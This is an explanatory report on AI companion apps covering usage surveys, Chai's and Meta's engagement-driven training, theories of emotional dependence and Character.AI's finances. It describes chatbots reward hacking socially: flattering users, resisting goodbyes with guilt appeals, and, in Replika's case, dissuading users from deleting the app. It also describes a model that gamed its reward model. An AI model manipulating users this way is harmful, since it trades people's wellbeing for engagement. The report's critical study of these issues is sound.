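# AI Companion Products: Emotional Dependence, Intimate Data and Oversight

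## What AI companions are and who uses them

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Some are companion apps, such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai, which companies design and market mainly for an ongoing personal relationship with a chatbot. Others are general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Companies sell these for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software, but some people also use them for company or emotional support. Public debate has focused on companion apps, but most people who talk to a chatbot for company seem to use a general-purpose assistant.

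### From ELIZA to mainstream products

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the first well-known conversational program, ELIZA, in 1966. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords and used a rule attached to the keyword to rephrase the sentence, so that a remark about being unhappy came back as a question about being unhappy. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects the patient's own words, a role that suited a program with no knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

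Eugenia Kuyda, a journalist turned entrepreneur, lost a friend in 2015 and made a chatbot from the friend's text messages. By her account, that experiment grew into Replika, which her company Luka released in November 2017. The free version offers the chatbot as a friend, and subscribers can make it a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Replika had 2 million users by January 2018, 10 million by January 2023 and more than 40 million in 2025, though these totals include people who tried the app once and left.

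Character.AI is more like a catalogue of characters, which users write themselves and publish for others to talk to. Many are drawn from fiction or modelled on celebrities. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded the company in 2021 and opened a public beta in September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By January 2024 the site had 3.5 million visitors a day, the great majority aged 16 to 30. The company barred under-18s from chatting with its characters in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

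By then companionship had spread into products with far larger audiences. Snapchat added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app in 2023, Meta added AI characters to its apps the same year, and xAI gave its Grok assistant animated companions in 2025. The way ordinary assistants talk to users has shifted too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which is anything a chatbot does to build a bond, such as claiming feelings, disclosing things about itself or showing investment in the user. Every model received the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10 against a rubric. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. An automated scorer may misjudge how a reply would strike a person, but it applied the same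 rubric to all the models, and the rise is steep for a ten-point scale.

### The parts of a companion product

A companion's replies come from a language model, a system that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so each time the user writes, the app assembles one long text from a written persona (a name, a history, a way of talking), notes or passages from earlier chats, the latest messages and the new one. The model then continues that text in the persona's voice. The saved notes and passages let a chatbot ask on Tuesday about the job interview the user mentioned on Sunday. On Character.AI, users build the persona themselves by writing a description and a greeting, adding sample dialogue and rating replies with one to four stars. Many products add a synthetic voice, generated pictures and messages that the bot sends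 unprompted.

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT also have these features, including a memory, a voice and a choice of personalities. Companion apps differ in that the persona is a friend or lover by default, and the advertising encourages users to treat it as one.

### How many people use them

Estimates run from a few per cent of a population to nearly three-quarters, mostly because researchers count different things.

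The best figures for Britain come from a survey that Kirk and colleagues conducted before a four-week trial. They asked a census-representative sample of 2,028 adults about their use of AI over the past year. Of these, 33% had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Such use was more common among younger people and much more common among heavy AI users.

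The survey also put users of dedicated companion products at 5% and users of general-purpose AI at 68%, but Kirk and colleagues do not say what group these are percentages of. If the 68% counts people who used an assistant for company, it cannot be a share of all 2,028 respondents, since only 33% reported any use of that kind. It is probably a share of that 33%. If the 5% is too, fewer than 2% of British adults had used a companion app in the past year, and about 22% had used a general-purpose assistant for company. If the 5% is instead a share of all respondents, one adult in twenty had used a companion app, which is still far fewer than had used an assistant for company.

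YouGov polled US adults for Elon University in May 2026 and found that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, according to *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the bot a friend. The definition is broad. *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions* lists entertainment and relationship advice among the uses, alongside romantic conversation and connection when alone. By that definition, almost 40% of adults under 50 are users, more than twice the rate among older adults.

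YouGov interviewed more than 4,000 adults, according to Newsday, but the detailed results in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) come from a sample of 1,000 adults who already use AI for emotional or social purposes. Elon University's finding that half feel better after talking to a chatbot while stressed or upset therefore applies only to these users, not to Americans in general.

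Emotional use of chatbots looks much less common when measured by messages than by people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Chatterji and colleagues of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance, 24.4% for seeking information and 23.9% for writing. The two measures are compatible because someone who sends ChatGPT two hundred messages about work in a month, and three about a quarrel with a sister, may count as an emotional user in a poll but add very little to the emotional share of messages. The 1.9% also excludes companion apps, and on a service with hundreds of millions of users it still amounts to a great many conversations.

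*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes the widest survey of young people. Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. It found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion must also have had a friend. Opinions of the companions varied widely by country. Almost half of Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was middling.

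The headline numbers in several surveys by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, are easy to misread. The latest survey, from October 2026, covers 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used "an AI chatbot or companion", according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The share rose from 36% of 9-year-olds to 73% of 13-year-olds. Because the question combines chatbots and companions, a child who asked ChatGPT one question counts the same as one who talks to a Character.AI persona every night. Attachment does not look widespread in these answers. Only 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without.

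An earlier Common Sense Media survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), asked more directly about emotional use. The polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for it in March 2026. Of the 86% who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all the children. This share rose with age, from 29% among AI users aged 9–12 to 48% among those aged 16–17. Most did so occasionally, with 13% of AI users doing so weekly or more often. Asked whom they would go to first about feelings or problems, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

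These numbers are hard to reconcile with the most quoted one, that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions. It comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers, 52% of whom were regular users. The survey excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions, but respondents could count ChatGPT or Claude if they used these "as companions", and they decided for themselves what that meant. A Pew Research Center survey that asked about named products found that 59% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT and 9% Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Teenagers use other companion apps too, so the share who have used any of them may be higher than 9%. Still, the 72% is better read as the share of teenagers who have ever chatted socially with an AI than as the share who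 use companion apps.

### Claimed benefits and concerns

Users and makers of AI companions claim that the products relieve loneliness, offer practice in talking to people and give support when nobody else is available. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that many of the Americans in the Elon poll spoke of comfort, confidence, motivation and good advice. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 40% of the children who used AI had practised conversations or social skills with it, and the figure was 47% among those who found it hard to make friends. The survey did not test whether their friendships improved. Some researchers also report that chatbots have eased suicidal thoughts.

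Emotional dependence is the concern that has drawn the most research. It means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that a person finds hard to reduce or that displaces other parts of life. Friends are also hard to give up, and that is not considered a disorder, but chatbots raise concern because they are always available and seldom disagree, and because their makers may profit from the attachment. More than a third of the users in the Elon poll thought their bot agreed with them too much, and a majority expected AI to deepen isolation and loneliness.

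Companionship also depends on self-disclosure, which means telling the chatbot personal or sensitive things about oneself. A product with a memory stores what users tell it, so their fears, sexual interests and family quarrels end up on a company's servers. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 71% of children knew that chatbots might use what they typed to train or improve the AI, but knowing this does not enable them to foresee who will hold their conversations in five years.

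Oversight concerns who examines these products before and after release, and which rules apply when a company sells them as entertainment or companionship rather than health care. For example, the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a chatbot trained on users' approval might foster dependence, but it takes observation to show that one does. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance so that they can attribute later differences to the conditions. Kirk and colleagues used this method to compare more and less relationship-seeking versions of one chatbot. Their participants talked to it for five to ten minutes each weekday over four weeks, so the results may not apply to someone who has had the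 same companion for two years. Researchers who test live apps, often by posing as users, learn how the products behave, but not how many real users encounter that behaviour or how it affects them. Surveys show how common a use or feeling is and what tends to accompany it. Gallup's researchers found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but warned that they could not tell whether loneliness led to the chatbot use, the chatbot affected their social lives, or something else explained both. Chat records preserve what people and bots wrote, but leave out the rest of the user's life. Interviews can fill in some of this for people who are willing to talk about it. Case reports and lawsuits follow individuals closely and can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to measure, but they don't show how common it is, and a legal complaint is one side's account until a court has tested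 it.

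## How chatbots are trained to hold attention, and why that could produce dependence

Companies that make companion chatbots seldom publish how they train them. The clearest early account comes from Chai Research, whose app, Chai, lets users write characters and talk to them as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. In March 2023 the company described using people's behaviour in the app to pick the replies most likely to keep them talking. Its language models were tiny by current standards, but the method is simple enough to follow in full. Meta published a much larger project with the same aim in 2026.

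### Chai's method in 2023

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a narrower body of text, in this case novels and other literature. They had found that ordinary conversation data made the replies bland, while fiction made them more captivating.

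They then built a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Reward models usually learn from paid annotators who rank replies, but this is slow and expensive, and annotators may not know what the app's users find engaging. The team instead used the app's existing records of whether a user wrote again after a reply, pressed the button to regenerate it, or gave it stars. In a blog post about the method, Chai Research lists the end of a conversation as one sign of a bad reply, alongside retries and edits. From more than 70 million replies a day, the app produced about 6 million end-of-conversation labels.

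For a conversation with N replies, the continuation label of reply number i is:

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ N − K, and yᵢ = 0 if i > N − K

K is the number of further messages a user must send for a reply to count as engaging. With K = 1, every reply that the user answered is labeled y = 1, and the last reply is labeled y = 0. (The paper's formula puts one reply in both groups, so this version follows the paper's description in words.) The reward model learned to estimate the probability that y = 1, given a reply and the conversation before it.

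The last step is called best-of-N selection. For each message from the user, GPT-J wrote M candidate replies, normally four, and the app showed the one with the highest score R:

r* = argmax R(r), over the candidates r₁, r₂, … , r_M

GPT-J itself did not change at this stage. All the pressure towards engagement came from choosing among things it might have written anyway.

To measure the effect, the team used mean conversation length. If D is a set of conversations and |C| is the number of exchanges in conversation C, then:

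MCL(D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ |C|, summed over every C in D

Chai Research's main target, which it calls its "north star", was day-30 retention, the share of new users who still send at least one message 30 days after joining. Measuring this takes a month and may expose many people to a bad model, so the company used conversation length as a quick substitute.

The team ran A/B tests, which are randomised trials of different versions of a product. Tests of conversation length ran for about 12 hours, and tests of retention followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. According to the abstract, conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. The largest gain in the rest of the text and tables is 54%, not 70%, and some other results still have an "X" where a number should be. The retention result is better documented and comes from comparing three reward models with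 the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have stayed until day 30, a 30% gain means 13 did. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the differences between them are less precise than they look. Even so, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Screening out replies that users would have rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought more people back. Some of the retention gain may therefore have come simply from better replies.

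Increasing the training data tenfold added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added about 5. A company that trains this way therefore has a strong reason to store its users' conversations.

The measure also leaves out the heaviest use. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations can skew an average, so Irvine and colleagues counted only those of up to 100 messages. That is a reasonable statistical choice, but it excludes the conversations in which dependence would be most likely to show. They also report nothing about users' mood, sleep or friendships.

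### A worked example

The following example is an illustration, not a finding. Irvine and colleagues do not report what kinds of reply their reward model favoured.

A woman tells her companion chatbot about a bad day at work. The first reply asks what happened, the second sympathises, the third asks about her manager and the fourth suggests how to raise the problem. She writes that she feels better and is going to bed. The fifth reply wishes her good night, and she closes the app. With K = 1, the labels for the five replies are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. With K = 2, they are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, so the useful suggestion also counts as a failure.

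A single conversation is little use for training a reward model, but Chai had millions. Suppose that when users say they are going to bed, a plain "good night" draws another message 10% of the time, while a reply like "before you go, can I tell you something?" draws one 40% of the time. An accurate reward model will score the two replies at about 0.1 and 0.4. The user's goodbye lowers the scores of all four candidate replies, so the plain "good night" gains no advantage, and the app shows the reply more likely to keep the user talking.

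Selection also makes such replies more common. If the language model writes a delaying reply one time in ten, the chance that four candidates include at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With 16 candidates, it is about 81%. Chai tested 16 candidates, which lengthened conversations by about a further 14%, but kept to four because of the cost and the wait. Users could see more clingy replies even if nobody at the company wrote or wanted them.

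Chai's combined label offers some protection, because a user who finds the delay irritating may regenerate the reply, which then gets a 0. But users who are touched by the delay won't regenerate the reply.

### What companies have published since

Chai's next paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used engagement as its measure of quality. For each reply, the app chose at random among three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. Each model continued a conversation that the others had helped to write, so their styles mixed. The team measured retention, the share of new users active on a given day, and engagement, the average time spent per visiting user. The mixture beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which has 175 billion parameters, on both. Lu and colleagues concluded that users found it more "engaging, entertaining and useful". Time spent is decent evidence that a chatbot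 is engaging and entertaining, but it cannot show whether the chatbot is useful or just hard to stop using.

The tests have also become much faster. Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, said in a January 2025 podcast interview (Latent Space, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI*) that the company evaluated 20 to 50 models a day by having 5,000 users rate each one, which cut the wait from 30 days to about three hours. A test that short can show which model is more entertaining, but not whether it causes harm that takes weeks to develop.

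Chai has since gone beyond choosing among candidate replies. Chai Research's *Applied Research* page lists direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model itself to produce preferred replies more often. The same page links improvements in the AI to "monetization and engagement", and according to a promotional article for Chai Research, such training has led to higher day-30 retention.

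The fullest recent account of training chatbots to hold attention is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It describes 15 versions of a model for the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase the breadth of engagement, meaning how regularly people used the characters during a test week, and its depth, meaning the amount of use among people who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on their predecessors. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

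Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team also trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, which is very close to Chai's continuation label. They used its predictions to help select training examples, but decided against optimising for them directly because signals from users misled the training in several ways. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. A continuation label penalises the last reply in a conversation, so it could teach a chatbot to put off the warm goodbyes that thumbs-ups tend to reward.

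Version 12 of Meta's model shows how such training fails. The reward model for user conversations scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high share, but in the live test the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The model had also begun to overuse emojis. The team noticed the problem because it was measuring engagement directly as well as predicting it with the reward model, and it afterwards aimed to keep the share below 65%. It had no comparable measure of users' well-being. Meta did screen characters, prompts and replies for safety, but its live tests would have counted a rise in engagement as a success even if users had grown lonelier.

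App features, as well as training, can bring people back. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for their first visit each day. Linky and Paradot also give it to users who switch on notifications, and some apps express worry when a user has been away. High retention in a live app may therefore be partly due to rewards and reminders, although a randomised test avoids this problem if both groups get the same rewards and reminders.

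### Theories of dependence

High engagement is not the same as emotional dependence. Four theories try to explain how one could lead to the other.

**Wanting that outlasts liking.** In the 1990s the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed that the brain handles the urge to get a reward separately from the pleasure of having it. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food, yet still showed the usual signs of pleasure when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. In addiction the reverse happens, and people crave a drug they no longer much enjoy. If the theory applies to companions, the urge to open the app should hold steady or grow after some weeks while enjoyment falls. The four-week British trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues measured the two separately. The theory matters for Chai's method because a continuation label records that a person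 wrote again, not whether they were glad to. For now the link to drugs is an analogy, and many habits become less enjoyable without becoming addictions.

**Path dependence.** Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that most people do not set out to find comfort in a chatbot. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about a colleague along the way, and gets an unexpectedly kind answer. The good experience raises their opinion of AI as a source of support, so they are more likely to turn to it next time. Shi and colleagues expect this effect to be stronger than it is between people, because human friends are sometimes busy or distracted, while a chatbot answers at any hour in much the same tone. The chatbot's memory and flattery also strengthen the effect.

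This loop could get stronger because someone who confides in a chatbot instead of a friend keeps learning how well the chatbot responds, but no longer finds out how well the friend would. A friend who responded clumsily once gets no chance to do better, and both people lose practice at having such conversations.

The theory predicts that a period of AI support will change whom people turn to later, including people who were never looking for company. In a 28-day trial by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, participants' stated preferences shifted as predicted, though Shi and colleagues caution that such answers may not match behaviour. A changed preference is also not in itself dependence, because people who had underrated chatbots may simply have corrected their opinion. It becomes worrying if it persists when better human support is available.

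Psychologists recognise an attachment by four signs: people seek closeness to someone, suffer when separated from them, turn to them for comfort, and draw on them for the confidence to do other things. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that companion users show all four, and that the products evoke them unusually strongly. A companion responds to the user, which a celebrity can't do, and is always available, which a friend isn't. It also seems to understand, validates feelings and does not judge.

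De Freitas adds that companions draw on the urge to look after others. When a chatbot appears hurt that the user is leaving, going means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. If this is true, making people more attached, for instance through personalisation, should make guilt appeals more effective at keeping them in the conversation. And if companions reduce users' contact with other people, feelings of responsibility for the chatbot should explain part of that reduction, even after researchers account for comfort-seeking.

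The second prediction, that a chatbot uses up a person's care for others, is more distinctive because most accounts of displacement assume that the chatbot satisfies a need for company. In De Freitas's own comparison, pets and people also draw on caregiving, though he sometimes calls this pull unique to AI companions. The difference with chatbots is that a company can adjust how needy they seem and test which level keeps users longest. He does not regard attachment itself as a harm, since secure attachment can help people live more independently.

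**Social reward hacking.** Unlike the previous theories, which start from the user's mind, this one starts from how the chatbot is trained. In AI safety, reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes a social version, in which an AI system uses social and emotional cues to shape what a person wants or believes. This earns the system short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, more self-disclosure or better ratings, while harming the person's long-term well-being. The paper's examples are excessive flattery and Replika chatbots that dissuaded users from deleting the app. It stresses that this can happen without the company or the user intending it.

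They also argue that standard methods of training AI to do what people want treat those wants as fixed and independent of the system, when a long relationship with the system changes them. Someone who has spent months with a flattering companion may come to expect flattery and rate it highly, and the company will then take the high ratings as proof of a good product. The theory predicts that stronger optimisation for short-term signals will produce more flattery and more resistance to goodbyes, and later lower well-being. Chai's and Meta's results show that such optimisation raises engagement, but not whether it lowers well-being, because neither company reports how users fared.

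### The case that companions supplement human contact

A rival view is that people keep using companions because the companions do them good. Beauchamp gave an example when he told Latent Space how Chai began. He had built chatbots for news and recipes, but hardly anyone wanted them. Then his sister made a therapist bot, and the next day he found that about 20 users had spent an average of 20 minutes on the app. The bot had not been trained with a reward model. In his view, people valued a conversation in which they could say anything without being judged, even at three in the morning, when a friend would not text back.

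Whether a companion app replaces human contact depends on what the person would otherwise have done. If a man talks to Replika at midnight, the app has replaced human contact if he would have called his brother, but not if he would have watched television or lain awake. Gallup found loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend, but they may have turned to it because they were already lonely.

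Companions might even help people connect with others. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness for a while, apparently because people felt heard. He also cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness chatbot felt more connected to their university afterward. A shy person can rehearse a difficult conversation, and someone who has calmed down may be better company. De Freitas considers the evidence that these benefits carry over to human relationships tentative. He also points out that the strongest studies suggesting the opposite, a four-week trial and a year-long survey panel, had no comparison group that did something other than use AI. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a companion is worse for social life than other ways of spending the same time.

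Chai's own data give some support to the view that engagement reflects value, since avoiding replies that users disliked did more for retention than prolonging conversations. But people also keep returning to cigarettes and slot machines, so retention alone doesn't show that a product benefits its users. A 30% rise in returning users could result from the chatbot becoming more helpful or harder to leave.

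### Observations that would separate the theories

These theories all predict that people will come back, so more data on engagement will not show which is right. They make different predictions about what happens to users' enjoyment, to their other relationships and to people who lose access.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting outlasts liking | The urge to use the chatbot holds or grows while enjoyment falls | Urge and enjoyment fade together |
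| Path dependence | People given AI support early on still choose it later, even when equally good human support is available | The preference fades soon after the assigned use ends |
| Attachment and caregiving | Losing a particular companion causes grief that an equally capable one does not relieve, and guilt appeals work best on attached users | Users switch easily, and guilt appeals work equally well on new users |
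| Social reward hacking | Stronger training on short-term signals brings more flattery and delayed goodbyes, then lower well-being | Engagement and later well-being rise together |
| Supplement to human contact | Time with other people holds steady or rises, compared with a group given a non-AI activity | Time with other people falls, compared with that group |

Several of these could be true at once for different people. A widower may gain company he would otherwise lack, while a teenager on the same app may stop answering friends. An average across all users could hide both effects, so researchers would need to follow individuals and record their actual calls and meetings as well as their stated preferences.

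Taking the chatbot away would be an especially good way to tell these explanations apart. If users crave it, they should feel a strong urge to return even if they had stopped enjoying it. If they are attached to it, they should miss that particular companion, and a new persona on an equally good model should be a poor substitute. If the cause is path dependence, they would accept almost any capable chatbot but still not turn to their friends. If the companion was only filling gaps in their lives, most should be disappointed for a while and then find something else to do, though those with nobody to talk to might be worse off for longer.

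Testing for social reward hacking requires a different experiment, in which a company varies the training and keeps the rest of the app the same. One group would get replies chosen by a reward model trained on whether users keep chatting, and another by a reward model trained on what users think of their conversations a week later. If the first group talks more and is worse off after several months, the training signal is the cause. Chai and Meta could already run most of this test, since they routinely assign thousands of users to different models. They would need to add a survey and follow users for more than a month.

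## How companion products are deployed, compared with business and frontier-laboratory AI

The same language model can be deployed in different ways. A bank can use it for customer service, the model's developer can offer it to the public as a general-purpose assistant, and an app company can give it a name and a past and present it as a friend. Snap did something similar to the last of these in 2023, when it built Snapchat's My AI on technology from OpenAI. The type of deployment largely determines who pays for a conversation, who tests the chatbot beforehand and who can intervene when something goes wrong.

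The table compares the usual arrangements for companion apps, models that businesses buy under contract, and new models from frontier laboratories (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that develop the most capable general-purpose models). Individual companies depart from these arrangements, sometimes greatly.

| | Companion app | Model sold to a business | Frontier laboratory's release |
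|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A minority of users, and advertisers | The business | Subscribers, businesses and some advertisers |
| Who uses it | The public, for company or role-play | The business's staff or customers | The public, businesses and app developers |
| What counts as success | Return visits, time spent, subscriptions | Work done, money saved, a renewed contract | Test scores, number of users, revenue |
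| Who writes the persona | The company or its users | The business | The laboratory |
| Who supplies the model | The company itself, a laboratory, or a free download | Usually a laboratory | The laboratory |
| Tests before release | Engagement tests and content filters | The laboratory's tests and the buyer's own trials | Tests for dangerous abilities and harmful replies |
| What the company publishes | Rules and safety features | Contract terms and security audits | A system card with test results |
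| Who monitors and can step in | The company, often with outside vendors | The business, while the supplier screens for abuse | The laboratory |
| Training on conversations | Usually allowed | Barred unless the business agrees | Often allowed unless the user opts out |

### Who pays, and for what

A business that buys a chatbot for its help desk wants each conversation to end soon. In 2023 Intercom, which sells customer-service software, introduced a price of 99 cents for each query its chatbot Fin resolved. Under that pricing, longer conversations would earn Intercom nothing extra and cost more to run. People use a companion app for the conversation itself, so the company has no resolved queries to count and instead measures time spent and return visits, as Chai did with day-30 retention.

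Frontier laboratories fall somewhere between companion companies and business AI providers. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they left having done what they came for. In the same post, it said it also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that the product was useful. Chai relied on much the same reasoning, and return visits are no better a guide to benefit in ChatGPT than in a companion app. In early 2026 OpenAI also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which gives it some income that grows with use.

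### Character.AI's accounts

Companion companies seldom publish their finances, but Character.AI's bankruptcy has exposed its own. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, swore a court declaration in October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes the declaration for the advertising trade. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds computing and pay figures that 404 Media took from the same declaration. Computing here mainly means renting the specialised chips that generate replies.

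| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions, August 2026 | $2.8 million |
| Advertising, August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Computing, average for January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, average for January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Subscriptions and advertising account for all of that month's $5.3 million in revenue, so the in-app purchases the company introduced in early 2026 either earned very little or are counted under one of those two categories.

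Revenue had been growing quickly and computing costs had been falling, but these changes were still not enough. Subscriptions brought in only $0.6 million in January 2024, and advertising brought in $0.5 million in July 2025, its first full month. Computing costs fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and then $7 million. Adams credited cheaper chips and a switch from building models to adapting open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, an analyst report, estimates that an engineering change in January 2026 halved the cost of generating each piece of text.

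The cost of running its product seems to have contributed more to Character.AI's collapse than its legal troubles did. Computing and pay came to about $9.5 million a month, so even in its best month for revenue the company would have lost some $4 million before spending anything on lawyers, marketing or rent. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports the company's own admission that the business was unsustainable even without its legal troubles. In its statements about the collapse, the company put legal problems first. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

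Rijo puts computing at 45% of costs. If that share covers January to August 2026, total costs were about $125 million, of which about $49 million went on neither computing nor pay. That remainder, about $6 million a month, would be a rough ceiling on legal fees, since it also had to cover marketing, outside vendors and everything else.

The lawsuits probably did more damage by deterring investors and buyers. A bank that Character.AI hired in August 2025 approached about 28 of them and got one proposal, which the company judged unworkable. Those who declined admired the product but thought "the litigation and regulatory overhang" too great, according to a banker's declaration described in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026). Adams and the banker were both trying to persuade a judge to approve a quick sale, which gave them reason to make the company's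 position sound hopeless. Within two months of the filing, the platform had a winning bid of over $32 million and a backup bidder, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The banker's account may still be right, because a buyer in a bankruptcy sale can often avoid liability for old legal claims.

### What an extra hour of chat is worth

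Character.AI's figures suggest that it lost money on its average hour of chat, even before paying staff, although critics often assume that companion companies profit from every additional minute. Adams reported about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the service. That comes to 720 million hours over a 30-day month. On that total, an hour of chat cost about 1 cent in computing and brought in about 0.7 cents, less than half of it from advertising. Rijo points out that the averages may date from before the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. An error in the number of hours would change both amounts but not the ratio between them.

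Long conversations could still help the company in other ways. Someone who talks for two hours a day may be more likely to subscribe, and a devoted audience impresses investors. Sacra's *Stack Ownership Shapes Character AI* gives a subscription price of $9.99 a month. At that price, $2.8 million represents about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of monthly users. The other 98% or so paid no subscription, though every message they sent cost the company money.

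Each source of income gives a company a slightly different incentive. Income from a flat subscription depends on renewal, and each extra message between renewals only adds to costs, so the most profitable subscriber stays for years and writes little. Advertising profit grows with the time people spend, as long as an hour of advertisements earns more than an hour of computing costs. In-app purchases depend on how much a user wants something at a particular moment, such as a picture from a companion or more messages that night. They give a company the most direct reason of the three to create a strong feeling and then charge for acting on it. All three pay a company for leaving users better off only to the extent that users notice the benefit and stay.

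Other companion companies have found cheaper ways to operate. Sacra estimates that Replika, with a smaller audience, earns more per user by relying on subscriptions, and that Chai reached about $40 million a year from more than 10 million users, helped by small models of its own. That is around 33 cents per user per month, less than Character.AI's 44 cents, so any advantage Chai has must come from lower costs. Across the market, companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). One company's failure is therefore weak evidence that companion products cannot be profitable.

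### Who writes the persona and who supplies the model

A bank that buys a model writes its instructions, tests them on its own questions and is accountable to its customers for the result. On Character.AI, members of the public write the characters, and there are far too many for staff to read each one. Futurism found characters accessible to minors that groomed users, promoted eating disorders or romanticised suicide. Karandeep Anand, then the company's chief executive, said that Character.AI was a role-play app, not a companion app. The distinction affects what users expect, but people can also grow attached to a character in a story, and the company's own figure of two hours of use a day suggests that many had a strong reason to return.

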